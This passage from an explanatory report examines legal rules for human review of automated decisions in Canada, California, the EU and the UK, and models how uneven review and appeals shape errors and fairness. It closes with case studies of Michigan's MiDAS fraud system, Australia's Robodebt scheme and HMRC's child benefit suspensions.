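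### Review that depends on impact or reliance

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, sets the level of human involvement according to how much a decision could harm someone. It has applied since 2019 and includes systems that only assist an official. Before using one, the department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score and one of four levels:

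| Level | Share of the maximum impact score | Expected impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A human must make the final decision |

This makes good economic sense because an office with limited staff can let software approve routine payments and use its reviewers' time for decisions that could lead to someone losing their home. In the earlier cost model, the levels roughly rank decisions by P, the loss to the person.

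The boundary between levels II and III matters most, and the department's own answers determine which side a system falls on. The questionnaire also awards points for mitigation, such as testing for bias and consulting experts. A department that earns at least 80% of those points gets a 15% deduction from the system's impact score. Suppose a system scores 58%, which is level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 49%, which is level II, so the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision. The possible harm to a person whose application the system wrongly refuses is the same, however good the mitigation is.

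Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can challenge the answers. They can't do that when a New York employer privately decides it is exempt. However, the directive is an internal government rule, and no independent regulator can fine a department for breaching it. At levels III and IV, it requires a human to make the decision but doesn't specify how much of the file that person must read.

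California's requirements depend on how much an employer relies on software to discipline or dismiss employees. Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from relying "solely" on software for these decisions (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the software's output, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result.

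Corroboration is a more specific task than review because the reviewer has to look for supporting evidence, not just raise no objection. The law suggests sources such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. But it also accepts "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". Suppose a faulty door scanner misses an employee's arrival on six mornings and the software recommends dismissal for absence. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find six absences and can truthfully say the data support the output, whereas one who asks the supervisor will probably discover the fault. The statute allows the employer to use either method.

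The law does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* expects litigation over the phrase. Employers face the same temptation here as in New York, because one that decides it relied only partly on the software has no duty to corroborate or to send the notice. California does make that claim harder to sustain. In a case over the human review rules, once someone has shown that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on it or that it followed the rules. (The clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. An employer might argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal.)

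The $500 penalty is small. If a proper investigation takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $120, so the penalty would deter the employer only if the chance of paying it were above 24%. The punitive damages and legal fees also mentioned in the law could make a violation much more expensive. Unionised workers may have other arrangements, because a collective agreement can waive the law if it provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

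California's new workplace AI statute does not protect job applicants. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a wider bill that also covered hiring and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He called that bill's restrictions "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*) and said that the state's forthcoming privacy regulations already covered part of the problem. Applicants in California must therefore rely mainly on those regulations and on discrimination law, while employees facing dismissal will also have the new statute from 1 July 2027.

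### Who checks, and what has followed

| Rule | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | ICO | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | In force, guidance still in draft |
| California privacy regulations | Privacy agency and attorney general | Several thousand dollars per violation | Duties on automated decisions begin 1 January 2027 |
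| New York City Local Law 144 | DCWP | $1,500 per violation per day | In force, enforcement under reform |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | High-risk duties begin 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Data protection authorities, for its rules on algorithms | As for the GDPR | National laws due 2 December 2026 |
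| M-25-21 | The agencies themselves and the White House budget office | No fine | In force |
| Canada's directive | The departments themselves and the Treasury Board | No fine | In force |
| California SB 947 | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | $500 per violation, plus possible damages | Begins 1 July 2027 |

The AI Act and the two Californian measures describe a competent reviewer in the most detail, but none of them can yet be enforced against a deployer. Until they apply, most people in Europe depend on Article 22 and its British successor. Authorities can impose very large penalties under these rules. For example, Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Uber's €825 million fine to Article 22. In British recruitment, by contrast, the ICO has so far relied on letters and voluntary commitments. The ICO expects employers to test their tools regularly and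 review them for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

A large maximum fine does little to help a person who doesn't know that their review was nominal. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so an employer that claims a manager made the decision should be able to produce evidence. But somebody has to ask for that evidence first, and the rejection email usually gives the applicant no reason to ask.

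## How does uneven review lead to unfair outcomes?

A wrong recommendation stands only if it gets past both the reviewer and any appeal. A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how many do. It adds two quantities for appeals to the earlier error rate (e), review rate (r) and catch rate (d). Of the people a wrong decision affects, a share s contest it, and a share w of those who contest it win. The share of adverse recommendations that are wrong and stand is then

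e × (1 − r × d) × (1 − s × w)

Suppose two benefit agencies use the same tool, and each gets 10,000 adverse recommendations a year from it. At each agency, 10% of these are wrong, and a proper review catches 60% of the errors it examines. The careful agency properly reviews 90% of its recommendations, and the hurried one reviews 10% properly. At both, 10% of wronged claimants appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win.

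| | Careful agency | Hurried agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 540 | 60 |
| Errors that survive review | 460 | 940 |
| Errors that appeals correct | 37 | 75 |
| Errors that stand | 423 | 865 |

Appeals correct twice as many decisions at the hurried agency only because its reviewers miss twice as many errors. About 64% of wronged claimants there would have to appeal for appeals alone to reduce the remaining errors to 460.

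### Wrong results, unequal treatment and unequal access

The 865 people in the last row are not getting money that the rules entitle them to. That would be unfair even if the agency had made the same mistake about everyone.

Uneven review also treats like cases differently. If two claimants have the same income, household and mistaken fraud flag, a reviewer has a 54% chance of clearing the one who lives in the careful agency's area and a 6% chance of clearing the other. If the tool was right about both claimants but a person read only one of the files, it is less clear that anything unfair happened, since both were correctly refused. The ICO would still object, at least in recruitment, where it says that human involvement "must be applied to every candidate".

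Some people are less able than others to get a wrong decision corrected. Two claimants may receive the same wrong refusal, but one knows she can appeal and has a free afternoon to spend on the phone, while the other works shifts and assumes the refusal is final.

An agency can avoid one of these problems and still have another. If it never reviewed a decision and allowed no appeals, it would treat like cases alike and give nobody an advantage in getting a mistake fixed, but all 1,000 errors would go uncorrected.

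### When the tool is worse for one group

Suppose the tool misreads irregular earnings, so that 15% of its adverse recommendations for people with irregular work are wrong, compared with 5% for people on a steady salary. Suppose also that reviewers treat both groups the same.

| | Irregular work | Steady salary | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points | 3 to 1 |
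| Hurried agency | 14.1% | 4.7% | 9.4 points | 3 to 1 |
| Careful agency | 6.9% | 2.3% | 4.6 points | 3 to 1 |

Uniform review reduces both error rates by the same proportion, so it narrows the gap between them but leaves their ratio unchanged. At the careful agency, review greatly reduces the number of people harmed, but irregular workers are still three times as likely as salaried workers to be wronged. Even if an agency reviewed every recommendation about irregular workers and none about salaried ones, the error rates would be 6% and 5%, so it would have to fix the tool to remove the difference.

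Review can also create a gap between groups that the tool did not have. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong for each group, but in the cases they examine, reviewers catch 70% of the errors about one group and 50% of those about the other, perhaps because they more readily accept advice that fits a stereotype. After review, 3.7% and 5.5% of recommendations are wrong at the careful agency, compared with 9.3% and 9.5% at the hurried one. The careful agency has the larger gap, although both groups face far fewer errors there.

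### Who contests a decision

The invented 10% and 80% are close to real figures from US health insurance, which has some of the best data on appeals, although the data rarely show whether software or a person made the original decision. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people, and they often require approval before treatment. In 2024 their insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

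Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million or so denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that four-fifths of these denials were also wrong. KFF adds that the original request may have only lacked a document, in which case the reversal doesn't show that the insurer misapplied its rules.

A patient's chance of winning an appeal against an insurer depends partly on whether an independent body checks the appeals that the insurer rejects. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically checks any denial that the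 insurer upholds. The other two markets have no such automatic check. The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers consider the first appeal more carefully when they know that upholding a denial will trigger this check.

Poorer people are less likely to appeal health insurance denials, according to *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), which drew on a survey of 1,340 US adults and 110 interviews. People who underestimated how often patients win also appealed less often. Scholars Strategy Network's summary of this research, *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, reports a gap of nine percentage points between someone earning $25,000 a year and someone earning $100,000. In KFF's *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*, 69% of people with a denied claim were unaware of their appeal rights, and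 85% filed no formal appeal.

Insurance records show a similar pattern. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) describes an analysis of 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. Claims from low-income patients were less likely to be contested and less likely to succeed, but education made no measurable difference. This suggests that time and help matter more than understanding the denial letter. Michal Horný, who led the research, suspects that low-income patients cannot spend hours on the phone. But the records don't show who contested each claim, and a clinic with a good billing department may do it for the patient. The difference in success was also fairly small. OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025) gives reversal rates of roughly 48% for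 low-income households and 52% for those with incomes above $100,000.

The evidence on race is mixed. Horný's team found that patients from marginalised racial and ethnic groups contested fewer denials but won more often when they did, perhaps because they contested only the clearest mistakes. *Rationing by Inconvenience* found that Black patients on Medicaid won less often. Both findings could be right, because the claims data Horný's team used cover only private insurance.

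With the nine-point difference in the model, 10% of one group appeals and 19% of another. If each group receives 10,000 adverse recommendations, the hurried agency leaves 865 errors uncorrected for the group that appeals less and 797 for the other, a difference of 68. At the careful agency the difference is 33, because fewer people need to appeal. Careful review therefore most helps people who would never have appealed. It also spares people the wait for an appeal. According to the Scholars Strategy Network summary, many patients who won their appeals had postponed care in the meantime, and 45% of those who postponed it said their condition got worse.

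### When only the high scorers get a reading

The hiring manager in the ICO's example gives the red candidates no meaningful review. Hardly anyone appeals either, so almost every wrongful rejection stands. The employer has no way of finding out about these mistakes.

Suppose the manager reads 60 green applications and hires ten people, nine of whom do well. That result would be the same whether the red group contained no good candidates or 50, so the employer is wrong to conclude from it that the tool is 90% accurate.

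Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because only the people a decision-maker accepts get an outcome, or "label". *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a bail judge, who can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing them. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had the same problem with a firm's records, which included demographic data on every applicant but hiring and offer outcomes only for those the firm had interviewed.

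A check for discrimination can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a tool rejects 30% of the good older applicants and 5% of the good younger ones. The older people who are hired may perform as well as the younger ones, so comparing staff would suggest that the tool treats both groups alike. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model on a different population from the one it will be used on can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness.

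Retraining the tool only on the people it accepted can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* includes a toy example in which everyone the model accepts turns out well. Each round of training then pushes the model towards its most extreme setting, because the training data include no rejected people whose success could correct it.

The employer could find some of these errors by reading a random sample of red applications. If 20 of 200 rejections are wrong and a reader catches 60% of the errors they come across, reading 20 files gives about a 70% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes a file, that takes less than half a day.

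Benefit agencies face a similar problem when staff review only the cases that software flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the main US food aid programme. Even when the software flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases brought 27 to that rate, because some types of error never trigger a flag. These results are only simulated, and they concern payment errors rather than wrongful refusals specifically.

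### Would it be fairer to leave the software alone?

People who review decisions disagree with each other and with themselves. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this unwanted variation noise in their book *Noise*, and distinguish it from bias, which is error in a shared direction. They cite a study in which judges gave an average prison sentence of seven years, but the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. Software given the same inputs should produce the same output. Sunstein (2022) concludes in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms prevent unequal treatment to the extent that they eliminate noise.

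The model supports part of this objection. Take two people in identical circumstances about whom the tool makes the same mistake. If each has a chance p of getting it corrected on review, where p = r × d, the chance that they end up with different results is

2 × p × (1 − p)

More review makes the treatment of these two people less consistent. The chance that they get different outcomes is zero with no review, 11% at the hurried agency and 50% at the careful one, the same as if a coin were tossed for each of them.

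It has also made each of them far less likely to suffer a wrong result, which is why consistency alone is a poor goal. For numerical judgments such as insurance premiums, the standard formula is

average squared error = bias² + noise²

A tool that sets every premium £300 too high has no noise, yet its total error is the same as that of underwriters who are right on average but typically miss by £300. Overcharging all customers equally does not reduce the harm to any of them.

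But reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturn 5% of the correct recommendations they review, the careful agency adds 405 errors and the hurried one adds 45. Including the errors that survive review, the careful agency still has fewer in total, 865 compared with 985. If reviewers wrongly overturned more than 6.7% of the correct recommendations they reviewed, though, reviewing more cases would add more errors than it removed. The extra review might still be worthwhile, because a wrongful refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, while a mistaken payment costs the agency some money. When an employer is filling one vacancy, a mistaken override may just move the harm to another applicant.

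Software does not always treat like cases alike either. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the wording, layout or polish of résumés while keeping the evidence of competence the same, then asked language models to choose between pairs of candidates. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of six set-ups at identifying stronger candidates, but the changes in presentation reversed 29.6% of its decisions, and 41.4% of Mistral-7B's. Both models are small and fairly old, and the profiles were constructed, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial hiring products. This sensitivity is not strictly noise either, because the inputs differ, but it could still cost an applicant a job because of formatting.

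Whether uneven review is unfair also depends on which cases are alike. Green describes a dilemma for officials, who must treat everyone equally by following rules and also respond to individual circumstances. A tool can compare people only on what it records. The Polish profiling software had no entry for homelessness, so two job seekers could have identical records even if one of them had nowhere to live. A counsellor would have been right to treat them differently, although the difference would have appeared as noise in the statistics.

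Sibony and Sunstein do not propose replacing people everywhere. They accept that the data behind an algorithm may be biased and that people may expect a fair hearing from a qualified human. Reviewers could use some of their remedies, such as asking separate questions about each part of a judgment or combining several independent opinions. If a second reviewer also reads each file and either can catch the error, d rises from 60% to 84%. This doubles the cost of review and works only if the second reviewer tends to notice different things.

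### What the model leaves out

Suppose that 60 of every 100 errors are obvious and 40 are subtle, and that every reviewer catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. Adding more reviewers would not raise the share of errors caught above 60%, and the appeal reviewer may well miss the same 40. The model is based on the assumption that errors are equally easy to catch at every stage, so it overestimates how many are caught when reviewers miss the same ones.

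Human reviewers and AI systems often struggle with the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and humans were right on only 8.9% of items. Simply combining human and AI judgments improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points, a small part of the gain that was theoretically possible. That study used general test tasks rather than decisions about people.

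The model also treats d as fixed when the tool changes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) shows why that is unsafe for face recognition. At stricter security settings, the algorithm made fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to spot. Suppose a stricter setting cut e from 10% to 2% and d from 60% to 20%. The careful agency would then have 164 errors after review instead of 460, but its reviewers would catch only 36 errors instead of 540. An agency that still assumed a 60% catch rate would estimate that only 92 errors remained.

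A more serious omission is that many organisations use the same tool. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all scored by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position turned the results into "recommend" or "do not recommend". Each position received 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read, so a person was unlikely to consider anyone the tool did not recommend.

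The models rejected 41.8% of applications. If each position had decided independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues still found more repeated rejection than expected by chance after allowing for differences in how selective the positions were. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 made-up applications to 108 US companies, where no single vendor did the screening, repeated rejection was about as common as expected by chance.

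The pymetrics data also show how averages can hide unequal treatment. When all positions were combined, every racial group passed the usual four-fifths test for discrimination. But when positions were tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Most applicants did not report their race, and the researchers did not measure whether the games predict success at work, so nobody knows how many rejections were wrong.

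Review at each employer can break the pattern. Suppose ten employers share a tool that wrongly gives one applicant a low score. The chance that all ten let the error stand is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, if they review as little as the hurried agency, but 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400, if they review as much as the careful agency. These figures hold only if reviewers at different employers catch errors independently of one another. If no reviewer can see the mistake, the applicant loses out at all ten employers.

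Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that shared algorithms do less harm than this suggests. If three candidates apply for two jobs, one goes without whether the firms use the same algorithm or different ones. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person in either case. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that a shared tool by itself causes unemployment. It is less reassuring for someone kept out of work for years by the same mistake, because a long spell of unemployment does more damage than an occasional rejection.

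The argument also depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would be more likely to find a job when firms used different algorithms, but only because there would be more jobs. Many benefits work roughly like that fixed score, so an agency that wrongly refuses an eligible claimant does not pay someone else instead.

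## What happened when benefit agencies removed human checks?

In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. Software had decided 40,195 of the cases by itself, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, the software had opened the case and passed it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. These figures, from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are about as close as real data come to the invented comparison between a careful and a hurried agency, but they are easy to misread.

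Agencies in Australia and the UK have also cut back human checks on benefit claims, and official inquiries later established what went wrong. In each case, some of the harm came from a bad rule, which would have hurt people even if staff had applied it by hand, and some from the missing check.

### How Michigan accused people of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), built under a contract worth more than $47 million, began flagging claimants in October 2013. The agency has not published details of how it worked, so Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes it using information from lawyers and court documents. While updating its systems, the agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

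MiDAS searched records going back six years and applied crude rules. One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a period even if they had worked for only part of it. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015, before his employer laid him off at the start of February. According to a lawsuit, the agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 in each, including the weeks when he was unemployed.

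Under another rule, if the employer's and claimant's accounts conflicted, the software accepted the employer's and treated the claimant's as deliberate fraud. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit her cleaning job, while Colvin believed she had been laid off. When the employer finally testified, in late 2019, she acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

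An accused person had two chances to object. First, MiDAS put a questionnaire in an online account that most people checked only while they were receiving benefits, and allowed ten days for a reply. Then the agency sent a letter, often to an old address, which started a 30-day appeal period. After that, the agency began taking money from wages and tax refunds. It demanded repayment plus a 400% penalty, so someone accused over $2,000 of benefits owed $10,000 before interest. Phoning the agency rarely helped. In one month of 2014, it received more than 260,000 calls during business hours and left about 90% unanswered.

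Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. By the time he reached someone by phone, he had missed the appeal deadline. He went bankrupt, gave up some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement before a judge dismissed the charge. A county sheriff's office turned down Colvin's 2017 job application because of the fraud charge and the debt. A judge dismissed her case in early 2020, nearly six years after the first letter. According to Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, others lost their homes. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 plaintiffs, an average of about $6,700 each.

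The Michigan agency had little financial reason to look for these mistakes, because an uncaught error could bring in money, whereas in the earlier cost model it cost the organisation £50. The fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

### What the 85% and the 44% measure

Many accounts, Carr's among them, give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from a partial review, which Michigan Public reported in December 2016 and which covered about 22,000 of the computer's findings. If those 22,000 belong to the 40,195 in the final count, the agency reversed about 20,500 of them and about 13,700 of the remaining 18,200, or 75%. The two batches together give 85%, so the percentages are compatible, but only the lower one describes the whole group. (The agency's categories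 may have shifted along the way. In May 2017 it said that about 28,000 cases had some staff involvement, and by August it counted 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.)

Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Accusing them of fraud was still a serious mistake. A person who was overpaid $1,000 through an honest error owes $1,000, but an accusation of fraud raises that to $5,000 and creates a record that an employer may find. The 85% figure is therefore a reasonable measure of unsupported fraud findings, but it overstates how often the agency pursued people who had been paid correctly.

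The agency's interim figures complicate this explanation. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. Without it, nobody could tell whether the claimant had worked in the weeks in question, and therefore whether they had been overpaid. In another 5% of reversals, there had been no overpayment.

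These interim figures also show that having staff handle a case did not protect people from the averaging rule. About 4,950 of the 14,454 findings, roughly a third, relied on averaging even though a member of staff had handled the case. This was probably because averaging was agency practice. An investigator who accepts an averaged wage as proof will reach the same wrong answer as the software, however carefully she reads the file.

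The 44% figure is terrible in its own right. About 9,900 people or cases (some people had more than one case) had a fraud finding that an investigator had handled but the agency could not support on review.

The difference between 85% and 44% may partly reflect which cases the investigators received, because cases were not assigned to them at random. For example, MiDAS may have referred cases with stronger evidence, or those in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire. Either would change the reversal rate regardless of what the investigators did.

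A second problem could hide a large benefit from review. The agency re-examined only cases that had ended in a penalty, so its figures leave out accusations that investigators rejected. Suppose the software sends investigators 1,000 accusations, 850 of them unsupported. If they uphold all 150 sound ones, and 44% of everything they uphold is unsupported, then they have upheld 118 unsupported accusations and rejected the other 732, or 86%. But the published percentages would be the same if the investigators had received a better set of cases, 44% of them unsupported, and rejected none.

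Appeals corrected only a few of the mistakes. They had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the combined total, which is unsurprising, since the first notice went to a mailbox that people had stopped opening. MiDAS stopped issuing fraud findings by itself in August 2015, and trained staff then investigated and decided every case. The change would help a claimant like Grifka only if the staff asked which weeks he had worked.

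### What Robodebt took away

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints much of the Commission's overview, which details what officers did before the scheme and what they stopped doing.

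The department had compared tax records with benefit records for years. Each year it picked the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person to look for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

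Under Robodebt, the tax record alone became enough to raise a debt. The person received a letter giving a gross income figure and a period of employment, and had to go online to explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply, or could not produce evidence the department accepted, the system calculated the debt and could add a 10% penalty. The department also went back about five years, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

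The plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them all. The projected savings depended on using as few people as possible, so the old check was incompatible with the budget from the start. Officers had also been choosing the worst cases to review, and the Commission thought those reviews had probably already recovered most of the money for the three years. The department seems to have assumed that the unread files contained as much overpayment as the ones officers had been reading.

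### How averaging made debts

Australian income support depends on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing that total evenly across the employment period the employer had reported, which could be the whole year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 in earnings across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work.

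13 × A$400 = A$5,200

She owes A$5,720 including the penalty, although she reported everything correctly. The formula also underestimates her earnings in the months she worked, but that does not cancel the debt because she was not claiming benefits then.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, so some averaged debts were the right size. But people with irregular work are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. In the pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it was predictable that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

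Replying did not reliably protect people. Some logged on and confirmed the correct total for the year, without any warning that the system would then average it.

The harm from the rule is easier to separate from the harm from missing review here than in Michigan, because the department also had a manual version. Services Australia, the agency now responsible for these payments, lists it as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". In 2015 staff handled cases instead of the online system, but they still used the tax record to raise a debt when someone did not respond, so the rule was equally unsound. Officers in the earlier system had protected people by obtaining their actual pay details. Putting staff back without that task would have restored very little of that protection.

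However, removing the old inquiries made the bad rule far more dangerous. Officers had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often after the person agreed that it reflected their real income. Once nobody was asking employers for the facts, averaging became the normal way to fill the gap. By late 2016, the department was also sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

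The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left averaging out and said no new law was needed. The Commission thought ministers and officials should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, after weeks of press reports about false debts, but they defended it. The government reduced the averaged debts to zero in 2020, according to the Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

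By then 526,000 people had received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a wider package, of which Robodebt was the largest part. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's cost to the government at A$565 million. The largest costs came only after the people affected had spent years fighting for redress, so nobody took them into account when the department removed the officers.

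### A human decision that the software skipped

Australia has since had a smaller case in which the lack of a human decision was itself unlawful. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, requires job seekers to attend appointments, apply for jobs and do other set activities. Those who persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can lose their income support.

Until 2022, decision-makers had to reduce or cancel the payments of people who kept missing these obligations. Parliament then changed the law so that a human decision-maker had to consider the person's circumstances first. The computer system, which iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes as "predominantly automated", was not updated to match. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it cancelled payments to 964 people, AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*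 reports.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found these cancellations unlawful (summarised in Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*). Information Age's *Not lawful* gives a total of 1,009. The additional 45 are automated cancellations under another section of the act, which the department paused on 24 September 2024, according to the Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

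The software kept applying the old law correctly and had no faulty formula like averaging. The process was therefore unlawful only because no official made the decision, but the financial harm is harder to attribute. Some of the 964 people would presumably have kept their payments if an official had asked why they missed their appointments, and others would have lost them anyway. A finding that the process was unlawful doesn't establish how many people are in each group.

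### Child benefit and the missing payroll check

In the autumn of 2025, thousands of British parents found that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had stopped their child benefit because it believed they had left the country. Some had only been on holiday. According to press reports, HMRC checked payroll records during a pilot but dropped the check when it expanded the scheme.

The reports were right, except that HMRC had moved the check to the end of its enquiries, by which time the payments had already stopped. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces the decision to a workshop in May 2025. HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of compliance work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff instead. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, for instance to tell a salary from a pension,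 and HMRC thought the temporary staff could not do it. In *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026), a Treasury minister, told Parliament that the purpose was "to streamline the process at an operational level". The auditors' account is more informative because it shows that HMRC dropped the earlier check for lack of qualified staff.

The scheme began with travel data from the Home Office, mostly details that airlines collect before a flight. HMRC knew that this data could not establish where someone lived. A family that cancelled its holiday at the last minute could appear to have left the UK. A parent who flew out and came home by ferry could appear not to have returned, because the first two stages used only flight data. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked whether people were still employed in the UK before opening an enquiry.

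| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The National Audit Office figures in the table give a rough estimate of how much harm came from skipping the payroll check. During the rollout, HMRC suspended payments to 14,156 people who turned out to be eligible or whom the payroll check later cleared. If HMRC had run that check first, 5,327 of them (38%) would have kept their money. The other 8,829 would still have had their payments suspended, because the travel match was unreliable and HMRC's policy was to stop payments before asking any questions.

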